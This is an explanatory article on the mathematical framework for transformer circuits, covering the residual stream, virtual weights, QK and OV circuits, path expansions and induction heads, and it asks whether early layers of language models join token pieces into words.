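# The mathematical framework for transformer circuits and the claim that early layers process words

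## Tokens, layers and the tools for looking inside

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces as the standard architecture. A transformer is a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers, and its successor GPT-3 has 96. Training sets the numbers inside each layer without anyone deciding in advance what the layer will do, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out afterwards what each layer computes.

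*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), mainly at the AI company Anthropic, gave that effort a shared mathematical language. It describes a transformer as a set of parts that all read from, and add to, one running vector. A simple account of what the layers do grew up around the framework: early layers join fragments of text into words, middle layers handle abstract content, and late layers turn concepts back into fragments. Whether this account is right about early layers depends a good deal on what counts as processing a word and which tool researchers use to look inside the model.

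### One sentence on its way through

Before a transformer processes a sentence such as "The Libertarian rowed to the bank", a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2. The transformer receives these tokens rather than letters or words. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build such a vocabulary, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. As a result, frequent words stay whole and rare ones are split into pieces, as *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) explains.

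Tokenizers split words based on frequency, not grammar. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) mentions one model whose tokenizer split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian", while GPT-2 splits it into "Liber" and "tarian". A missing space can also change the split. In an example from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), "Harvard" is a single token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. If a tokenizer splits "Libertarian" after the "t" and keeps the other words whole, the sentence "The Libertarian rowed to the bank" has seven tokens: The, Libert, arian, rowed, to, the, bank.

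Next comes the embedding. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position, so that the starting point at position $i$ is

$$x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i,$$

where $e_{t_i}$ belongs to the token and $p_i$ to its place in the sequence. Nothing about the neighbours enters at this stage. In GPT-2 the token "iens" can end either "sapiens" or "aliens", and apart from position it starts out as the same vector in both.

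From here on the model keeps one vector per token, and every layer adds something to it. (The running total is the residual stream, whose algebra comes next.) A layer has two steps, and only the attention step moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side. At "arian", a head computes a score for each token so far, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds at those positions:

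$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ determine which positions the head reads from, and the fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. Because $j \le i$, information flows only from left to right. The vector at "Libert" never receives anything from "arian", so a representation of the whole word can form only at "arian" or later.

The second step, the MLP, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix $W_{in}$ to get a longer list of numbers, often four times as long, and applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each entry. It then multiplies by $W_{out}$ to return to the original length, giving $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$. Each entry of the long list is a neuron. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the columns of $W_{in}$ as pattern detectors, each of which controls how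 much of a matching row of $W_{out}$ is added to the stream. Because $g$ is nonlinear, a neuron can respond to a combination of inputs. For example, once attention has brought information about "Libert" to the position of "arian", there can be a neuron that responds only when both are present.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns each vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. During training, this happens at every position, including in the middle of words. At "Libert", for example, the correct next token is "arian". A model that joins the pieces of a word in its early layers must therefore also be able to predict them one at a time in its later layers.

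When a model fails to join the pieces of a word, it can predict the wrong continuation. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that the tokenizer of Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, would keep whole. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word, "draft" or "diet". They also compared, deep in the network, the vector at the end of each split word with the vector of the intact word. Among the fifth of words where the two vectors were most alike, the model's top prediction was the same for both versions 78% of the time, against 24% in the bottom fifth. Since the splits were artificial, these figures don't tell us how often models make such errors on ordinary text. They do show that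 the model has to join the pieces and that its predictions are measurably worse when it fails. Models also have to combine whole words, as in "social security", where neither token alone carries the meaning of the phrase.

### Three meanings of "lexical"

People who write that a layer does lexical processing can have quite different jobs in mind, and the example sentence contains all of them.

The vector at the third position may carry the information that the token there is "arian". The embedding supplies this information, so the only open question is how long it survives as later layers write over it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses "lexical" in roughly this way, for how well one can recover the input token from a layer's vectors. It also uses the word for the tendency of two sentences to have similar vectors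 inside a model because they share tokens.

The same vector may also carry the information that the word is "Libertarian". No lookup table supplies that, so attention has to fetch the first piece and something has to combine the two. This joining is called detokenization, and Kaplan and colleagues have it in mind when they propose that models hold an "inner lexicon" of whole words.

"Bank" is a single token, so there are no pieces to join. The remaining task is to select the right meaning, and "rowed" is the clue. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) study this task in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* by comparing sentences that share a word but differ in its sense with sentences that share a sense but use different words. They use "lexical" to refer to a word's form rather than its meaning.

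A vector can do well in one of these three respects and badly in another, and much of the disagreement about early layers comes from confusing them. For example, token identity can stay readable in deep layers even if early layers have already joined "Libert" to "arian", because the vector can hold both kinds of information.

### Four tools and what they can show

A probe is a small classifier. Researchers run a model on many inputs, save the vectors from one layer, label them with some property, and train the classifier to predict the label. If it succeeds on vectors outside its training set, the layer contains the property in a form the classifier can detect. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that high accuracy is only a correlation, not evidence that the model uses the information. The probe may also have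 learned the task itself, so careful studies train a second probe on scrambled labels as a baseline. Failure is ambiguous too, since a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the final unembedding to the vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2. When the input broke off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" as an intermediate guess, while the final prediction was "oregressive". The readings from the earliest layers were often nonsense, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what the vectors contain.

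That warning matters especially for early layers, because the lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and early ones may well not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. It measures how small changes at a given layer affect the final vectors, averages this over a thousand prompts, and uses the average to translate the layer's vector before unembedding it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, and lists among the paper's claims that both lenses work and the new one works better. Even so, readings from roughly the first third of the network remain noisy, so an unreadable early layer is weak evidence that nothing is happening there. In their basic form, both lenses can also show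 only single tokens, so a word like "Libertarian" that has no token of its own cannot appear whole. Both also interpret a layer's vector in terms of the model's output. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to read the current word rather than the next one, so they replaced the unembedding matrix with the input embedding matrix.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing that component's contribution. The experimenter sets the component's output to zero, or replaces it with its average over many inputs or its value on another input, and measures the effect. Busigin and Pinter zeroed the output of the MLP in the second layer (their Layer 1) at the last piece of split words. In late layers, the similarity between the vectors for the split word and the same word left intact fell from 0.95 to 0.78, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

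Ait Hou and Hwa used averages, and their results support running probes and ablations together. In GPT-2, they removed 142 neurons that respond to one sense of a word. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. The reverse experiment was less clear, because perplexity rose by 0.55, a smaller change than the 0.64 drop from removing random neurons on the same sentences. Removing neurons that ignore sense changed little either way. Yet probes could recover the word form from those same neurons about 85% of the time, and about as well from a random group. Word form is probably spread so widely that no small group of neurons is indispensable for it.

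So a small effect doesn't prove that a component does nothing. Later components may also make up for the loss, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair. A large effect can mislead too, because zeroing a component gives the rest of the network vectors unlike any in training, and some of the damage may come from those unfamiliar inputs alone. This problem is most extreme for the first layer. According to *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), removing it leaves later layers without information about the immediate context and throws them off distribution. That makes it hard to tell what the first layer specifically contributed.

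Activation patching avoids some of these problems by using vectors from real runs. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model processes "Paris is in" and "Rome is in" in separate runs. Copying one MLP output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France", so that output carried information that distinguishes the two cities. Busigin and Pinter apply the same method to "poor" ("po" + "or") and "error" ("err" + "or"). Both words end in the same token, so any difference at that position must have come from the first token. When they copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the late vector came to resemble the one for "poor".

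A patch like this gives causal evidence, but that evidence depends on the chosen pair of inputs. It can't detect anything the two inputs share, such as the fact that a country should come next. A successful patch also doesn't show that the model has no other route to the same result. Kaplan and colleagues use a related method to get past the single-token limit of the logit lens. They copy the vector from the last piece of a split word into a prompt to repeat a word, then check whether the model writes out all the pieces.

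Models seem to represent far more features than their vectors have dimensions, which complicates all of these tools. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models fit in more features by using directions that are only close to perpendicular. The features then interfere a little, which is tolerable as long as few of them are active at once. A single neuron therefore helps represent several unrelated features, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* presents neurons for compound words as probably the first example in a real language model. However, a neuron with two apparent meanings isn't always evidence of superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that a neuron that responds to both meanings of "bank" may simply be encoding the word, and that standard measures would still count it as superposition.

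### Three views of the early layers

The best-known view is that early layers turn tokens into words, so that later layers can work with whole words and names instead of the tokenizer's fragments. Rizwan and colleagues' results favour a second view, that word form shapes a model's representations at every depth. A third view is that early layers already use wider context. Its supporters can cite *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025), which reports hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text.

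## The residual stream and the sum of paths

All three views are claims about what the early layers add to a vector that later layers read. Testing them requires separating one layer's contribution from everything else in that vector. Elhage and colleagues set out an algebra for doing this that needs little more than matrix multiplication. They acknowledged that most of the observations were already known, and saw their contribution as using them to reverse-engineer trained models.

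### A running sum

Let $x_i^0$ be the vector at position $i$ straight after the embedding, and $x_i^L$ the vector after the last of $L$ layers. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and the output of its MLP, so

$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h \text{head}^{l,h}(i) + \text{mlp}^{l}(i)\Big).$$

This running total is the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. The stream does no processing of its own, and the layers have no other way to pass information to one another, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. (Some newer models keep several streams in parallel, like those in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), but the standard transformer has one.)

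The heads within a layer also add their outputs separately. This is hard to see in the original description of the transformer, which places the heads' results side by side and multiplies them all by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the same calculation into a sum with one term per head.

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the final vector into token scores. Since multiplication distributes over addition, the scores are also a sum:

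$$x_i^L W_U = x_i^0 W_U + \sum_{l,h} \text{head}^{l,h}(i)\,W_U + \sum_l \text{mlp}^l(i)\,W_U.$$

As Ferrando and colleagues point out, this makes it possible to measure how much each component directly adds to the score of a predicted token, a method called direct logit attribution. On its own, it is a poor guide to early layers, because an early component can add almost nothing to the scores directly but still affect them greatly through later components that use its output.

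### Virtual weights

Components read from the stream with one matrix and write to it with another. Suppose the neurons of an early MLP have activations $n$. The MLP adds $nW_{out}^{1}$ to the stream. When a later MLP multiplies the stream by its own input matrix $W_{in}^{2}$, the result includes the term

$$n\,W_{out}^{1}W_{in}^{2}.$$

The product $W_{out}^{1}W_{in}^{2}$ contains what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. It works like a set of direct connections between the two MLPs, even though the model stores no such matrix. (They treat vectors as columns, so their products run in the opposite order.)

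Suppose that in a three-dimensional residual stream, an early neuron writes in the direction $(1, 0, 2)$ and a later neuron reads with weights $(3, 5, -1)$. The virtual weight between them is $1\cdot3 + 0\cdot5 + 2\cdot(-1) = 1$, so each unit of activity in the early neuron adds 1 to the later neuron's input. If the later neuron instead read with weights $(0, 5, 0)$, the virtual weight would be zero, and the early neuron's activity would have no direct effect on it.

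The number of layers in between does not affect this calculation, because those layers only add to the stream. They may also read the early neuron's output and pass on something derived from it, but these indirect paths are separate terms in the sum. An attention head has three input matrices, for queries, keys and values, so each earlier component has three sets of virtual weights into a later head (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026).

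Layer normalization complicates this in real models. Before each read, the model subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. The division depends on the input, so virtual weights are exact only up to a scale factor that varies from vector to vector. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their main equations and warn that it makes paths through different layers harder to compare.

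### Why the stream has no preferred axes

Only the products of output and input matrices matter, which leaves the coordinates of the stream arbitrary. Let $R$ be any rotation, so that $RR^{T}$ is the identity matrix. Replace every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding, with $W_{out}R$, and every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding, with $R^{T}W_{in}$. Then

$$W_{out}R\,R^{T}W_{in} = W_{out}W_{in},$$

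and, normalization aside, the model makes the same predictions as before, although nearly every number in its stream has changed. Nothing in the architecture therefore gives the stream's 317th coordinate a meaning of its own. Neurons are different, because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately and a rotation would change the result.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied this rotation to a trained model whose normalization they had modified to treat all directions alike. The loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed at about 3.02. The change was much smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points.

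Yet some coordinates stand out in trained models. In a model with a 1,280-dimensional stream, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, their values would be spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out normalization and rounding error as causes, and suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update for each weight separately.

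Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested that suspicion by training GPT-2 models with different algorithms. They measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for values on a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. It was 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain gradient descent. A version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates removed the outliers without making the model worse. The favoured coordinates therefore seem to be an unnecessary side effect of training. They can still distort comparisons between raw stream vectors, because a few huge coordinates can dominate a similarity score.

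### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four matrices. In GPT-2 Small the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each reduce a stream vector from 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ expands the head's result back to 768. To compute how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, the model takes the query $x_iW_Q$ and the key $x_jW_K$, multiplies them together and divides by the square root of the head's size $d_h$:

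$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_QW_K^{T}.$$

The softmax turns these scores into the attention weights $a_{ij}$. The head applies the matrix $W_{OV} = W_VW_O$ to whatever it reads.

Queries, keys and values no longer appear as separate objects. One matrix, $W_{QK}$, determines which positions the head attends to, and the other, $W_{OV}$, determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The rewriting is only for understanding the model. Multiplying out the matrices in a running model would waste computation, because in GPT-2 Small $W_{OV}$ has 589,824 entries, while the two narrow matrices that produce it have 98,304 between them.

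In the first layer, both circuits connect tokens directly. If $t_i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the entry for token $i$, then $t_iW_E$ is that token's embedding. The matrix $W_EW_{QK}W_E^{T}$ therefore has one entry for each pair of tokens, such as how strongly "in" attends to "keep". The matrix $W_EW_{OV}W_U$ shows how much attending to "keep" raises the score of "mind". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its analysis of small trained models on these two matrices.

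The OV half is linear in the stream, but the QK half isn't, because it multiplies two stream vectors together and then applies the softmax. Elhage and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, save every attention weight, and run it again on the same text with those weights held fixed. The $a_{ij}$ are then constants, so if the model has no MLPs and we ignore normalization, the second run uses only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. The output is therefore linear in the tokens, meaning that the scores are the sum of separate contributions from each input token.

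Freezing the pattern gives a linear function that describes the model only on that one text, and a different text would produce a function with different weights. Explaining why the head attended to "keep" requires a separate analysis of the QK circuit.

### One layer, path by path

The models that Elhage and colleagues expand have attention heads but no MLPs. They also supply position only to the queries and keys, so each stream starts as the token embedding alone. For one layer, multiplying out the sum gives

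$$\text{logits}_i = \underbrace{t_iW_EW_U}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}^{h}\,\underbrace{t_jW_EW_{OV}^{h}W_U}_{\text{path through head }h}.$$

In a path expansion, each term follows one route from an input token to the output scores. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms brings in earlier tokens through a single head.

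Suppose a text contains "keep" and has just reached "in", and consider the score for "mind" as the next token. The numbers are invented. The direct path from "in" gives "mind" a score of 1.0. One head attends from "in" to "keep" with weight 0.8, and its OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is 3.0. The rest of its attention falls on tokens whose entries for "mind" are zero. The total is

$$1.0 + 0.8 \times 3.0 = 1.0 + 2.4 = 3.4.$$

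Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the head's 2.4 multiplies the odds of "mind" against any token it leaves unchanged by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11.

The OV entry of 3.0 depends on "keep" and "mind" but not on "in", which limits what a single head can express. A head that raises the score of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise it after "keep … in" if it attends to "keep" in both places. The second increase is an error, which the direct path can counteract by giving "bay" a low score after "in". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their trained one-layer models.

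In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did a similar expansion on a one-layer model that includes an MLP. They trained the model without normalization so that the matrix products would be exact, and replaced the MLP with an approximation whose units are easier to interpret. The model had 2.9 million parameters, and its expansion had about 331 million virtual weights.

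In one example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", although "E" is not the top-scoring token on any of the three paths to the output. The top token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three.

The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output raises "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. Other paths outweigh it, so it does little harm. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute such weights to superposition, since tokens that share a small stream can't avoid some unwanted connections. They could remove the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output while raising the loss by only 0.01. Removing weights by size instead did much more damage. A large virtual weight between an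 early and a later component is therefore a reason to test whether the model relies on the connection, but doesn't establish that it does.

### Two layers and 169 paths

With two layers, the heads in the second read what the heads in the first have written. Let $X$ be the table of embedded tokens with one row per position, and let $A^h$ be the table of attention weights for head $h$. The head turns $X$ into $A^hXW_{OV}^h$. If $h$ runs over the first layer's heads and $k$ over the second's, then substituting the first layer's output into the second gives

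$$X + \sum_h A^hXW_{OV}^h + \sum_k A^kXW_{OV}^k + \sum_k\sum_h (A^kA^h)\,X\,(W_{OV}^hW_{OV}^k),$$

and multiplying by $W_U$ gives the scores.

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and $12 \times 12 = 144$ paths through two. The total is 169, or $(1+12)^2$, because at each layer a path either passes through one of the 12 heads or skips the layer. A model of ordinary depth, with twelve such layers, would have $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, which is too many to inspect one by one.

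The two-head terms have the same form as a single head, with $A^kA^h$ as the attention pattern and $W_{OV}^hW_{OV}^k$ as the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call them virtual attention heads. If both heads attend to the previous token, the pair attends two tokens back. In the earlier example, suppose a second-layer head attends from "in" to some word in between with weight 0.5, and at that word a first-layer head attends to "keep" with weight 0.6. Through that word, the pair attends from "in" to "keep" with weight $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. If the combined OV entry for "mind" is 2.0, the path raises the score by 0.6, from 3.4 to 4.0.

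To measure how much these paths matter together, Elhage and colleagues devised a way to remove them without computing each one:

1. Run the model and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the stream. The predictions now come from the direct path alone.
3. Run it a third time, adding the outputs saved in step 2 in place of the heads' current outputs. The predictions now include the direct path and all single-head paths, but no two-head paths.

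The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much each group of paths contributes. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that paths through two heads contributed little in its two-layer model, but predicts that such paths will matter more in larger models.

MLPs prevent the full expansion because the nonlinear function $g$ applied to a sum isn't the sum of $g$ applied to each part. A path through an MLP therefore has no value independent of the other paths that enter it. One can still list which components read directly from which. In a two-layer model with MLPs, the first attention step reads only the embedding, the first MLP reads two sources, and so on up to the unembedding, which reads five. That makes $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$ direct connections, the number that *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses in its study of a small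 trained model.

### Three ways for heads to combine

*Formalizing composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines Q-, K- and V-composition as an earlier head's output affecting a later head's queries, keys and values, respectively. The two-head paths above are V-composition, which changes what the later head copies. Q- and K-composition change which positions it attends to.

The difference shows up when one expands the later head's attention score. Let $o_i$ be what an earlier head added at position $i$. Leaving out the scaling, the score is

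$$(x_i+o_i)W_{QK}(x_j+o_j)^{T} = x_iW_{QK}x_j^{T} + \underbrace{o_iW_{QK}x_j^{T}}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{x_iW_{QK}o_j^{T}}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{o_iW_{QK}o_j^{T}}_{\text{both}}.$$

With 12 heads in the first layer, the query side and the key side each have 13 parts, so the score for each second-layer head also has 169 terms. None of these terms appears in the path expansion of the output, because the attention patterns are held fixed in that expansion.

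The split word "Libertarian" can illustrate all three. Suppose a head in the first layer copies information about "Libert" to the position of "arian".

- Through V-composition, a later head that attends to "arian" from "rowed" can pick up the information about "Libert" as well.
- Through Q-composition, a later head at "arian" can search the earlier text for something related to the whole word.
- Through K-composition, a later head that is searching for "Libert" can find the position of "arian". If "Libert" occurs again further on, such a head can attend from there to the earlier "arian" and raise its score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in their two-layer model and named the later head an induction head.

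In all three cases the first-layer head might add almost nothing to the output scores directly.

To find pairs of heads that combine, Elhage and colleagues multiply the relevant matrices and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For V-composition the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h}W_{OV}^{k}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{k}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads the directions in which the earlier one writes most strongly. A software bug affected the diagram of these scores in the 2021 paper. The corrected version, which they added later, shows more composition than the original, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

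Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few strongly weighted directions can dominate the score. Their alternative ignores the strength of the weights and measures only how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from. In a two-layer model, it picked out both of the expected pairs of heads, while the older score was high for only one. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, the two measures agree closely, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. These are the pairs a researcher would want to study, so neither measure can replace an intervention on the running model.

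### A crowded stream

Heads and neurons have to share the stream's dimensions. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a layer typically has 12 heads that each write to 64 dimensions. This is exactly enough to fill a 768-dimensional stream without overlap, so a second layer of heads has to reuse some of that space.

MLPs make the shortage worse, because each usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about $25 \times 4 = 100$ times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and about as many neurons lie ahead. If the stream has 1,600 dimensions, about 160,000 neurons have written to it. Their directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so Elhage and colleagues expect the stream to hold information in superposition and to be hard to interpret directly. But space is scarce only if many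 of those neurons are active at once, and this count doesn't measure how often that happens.

A model could free space in the residual stream by deleting information that later layers no longer need. Since layers can only add to the stream, they would delete information by adding its negative. For a direction $u$ of length 1, a component that reads the amount $x\cdot u$ and writes $-(x\cdot u)u$ leaves nothing in that direction. Elhage and colleagues call this memory management. They saw hints of it in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and in heads that attend mainly to their own position and write a negative version of what they read. They cautioned that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

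*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can write values to the residual stream, read them and delete them. Its constructions need deletion because they apply the same layers repeatedly, and old results would otherwise interfere with new ones. The proof does not show that training produces transformers that do this.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found deletion in a trained four-layer model. Nearly all of one first-layer head's output remained in the stream after the second layer, but only 12% remained after the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they cancelled about 91% of the original output. When they removed the first-layer head's output from the value inputs of those six heads, 91% of it remained in the stream after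 the same step. The six heads were therefore writing in the opposite direction in response to the first-layer head's output.

The same experiment shows that reading the sum term by term can mislead. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution indicated that the first-layer head was raising "bottom" above "top". Yet the apparent contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, so the head can't have been using the prompt to choose between the two words. Later heads cancelled much of this apparent contribution. The study covers one head in one small model and doesn't show how common such deletion is in large ones.

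The token's own embedding also stays in the sum up to the last layer unless some component cancels it. If a probe can no longer recover the token from a deep layer, a component may have canceled the embedding, or later additions may have become so large that the probe can't detect it.

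## What the framework says about early and late layers

The 2021 paper claims much less about depth than the idea that early layers build words, which people often trace back to it. Elhage and colleagues analysed models with zero, one and two layers, all without MLPs, and asked what each extra layer makes possible. Their results are mostly about which components depend on the output of which others.

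### Zero layers: which token follows which

A transformer with no layers consists of the direct path alone. Its scores are $t_iW_EW_U$, and at best it can learn how often one token follows another. If "Obama" follows "Barack" 80% of the time, training pushes the entry for that pair towards $\log 0.8$, plus a constant shared by all possible next tokens, and the softmax turns this back into 80%. The model can only approximate these frequencies, because it has to represent a table of 2.5 billion pairs using a stream of perhaps 768 dimensions.

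Because layers only add to the stream, this direct path from the embedding to the output exists even in a 96-layer model, though what it learns changes with the model's depth. In deeper models, other components predict some of the common pairs, and the direct path predicts pairs they miss. According to Elhage and colleagues, these are often pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict.

Later layers can use the embedding to identify the current token, while the unembedding converts it directly into a first guess at the next one. If the unembedding just reversed the embedding, $W_EW_U$ would be the identity matrix and the direct path would predict that every token repeats itself. So even before the first layer, the residual stream holds some information about the output as well as the input.

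The two kinds of information can occupy different parts of the stream. Elhage and colleagues looked for the main directions of variation in the embedding and unembedding matrices of wide models, and found both matrices concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. The matrices shared only some of these dimensions. This leaves most of the stream free for the layers' output.

### One layer: skip-trigrams

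An attention head can add information from one earlier token. Elhage and colleagues describe the resulting rules as skip-trigrams, which have the form "A … B C". If A occurred earlier and the current token is B, the rule raises the score of C. One rule they found in their trained models was "Israel … K", which raises the score of "nes" and so helps spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

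Most heads in the one-layer model used much of their capacity for copying. A copying head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's score. To count such heads, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the matrix $M = W_EW_{OV}W_U$. If a combination of tokens $v$ satisfies $vM = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ positive, attending to that combination raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the weights. The measure doesn't prove that a head copies, because a head whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to.

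Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that partly specialise in copying words the tokenizer sometimes splits. "Ralph", like "Harvard", is a single token after a space, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the score of "alph" as the next token.

This is lexical processing of a sort, and it happens in the first layer, but it runs in the opposite direction from detokenization. Detokenization would join "R" and "alph" into a representation of the name. The head instead starts from a whole word elsewhere in the text and produces the next piece of its spelling, which the three-stage picture places in late layers. The model has only one layer, so we can't tell from this example where a deeper model would do this.

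Skip-trigrams also simplify what one layer can do. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others. In the earlier invented example, a head attended to "keep" with weight 0.8, and its OV entry of 3.0 added 2.4 to the score of "mind". If we insert a token that attracts as much attention as "keep" but has no effect on "mind", the weight on "keep" falls to $0.8/1.8 \approx 0.44$ and the head adds only 1.3. The strength of the rule "keep … in mind" thus depends on a fourth token. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the weights depend on all the earlier tokens. Because of this competition, a one-layer model's prediction can depend on a combination of two earlier tokens, which is impossible with a sum of separate skip-trigrams. So even without an MLP, a first layer can be sensitive to more context than a list of its strongest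 rules suggests.

### Two layers: induction heads

Heads in a second layer can use the output of heads in the first. In their small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that heads combined mainly to form induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head raises the probability that the model predicts "Sally" next, assuming each word is a single token.

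1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" copies information about "Aunt" to that position.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Aunt" searches for a position whose preceding token was "Aunt". It finds "Sally".
3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

The path expansion shows why this needs two layers. Suppose the previous-token head $p$ attends entirely to the position before it. At position $j$ it then adds $t_{j-1}W_EW_{OV}^{p}$ to the stream. When the induction head at position $i$ computes its attention to $j$, the score includes the term

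$$t_i\,\big[W_EW_{QK}(W_{OV}^{p})^{T}W_E^{T}\big]\,t_{j-1}^{T}.$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If the matrix in brackets has large diagonal entries, the term is large when the two tokens are the same. In a one-layer model, the key at "Sally" contains only "Sally" and its position, so no head can search for "the token that came after Aunt". A head can still make "Sally" more likely because the name occurred earlier and often follows "Aunt", but it can't take into account how this text used the name.

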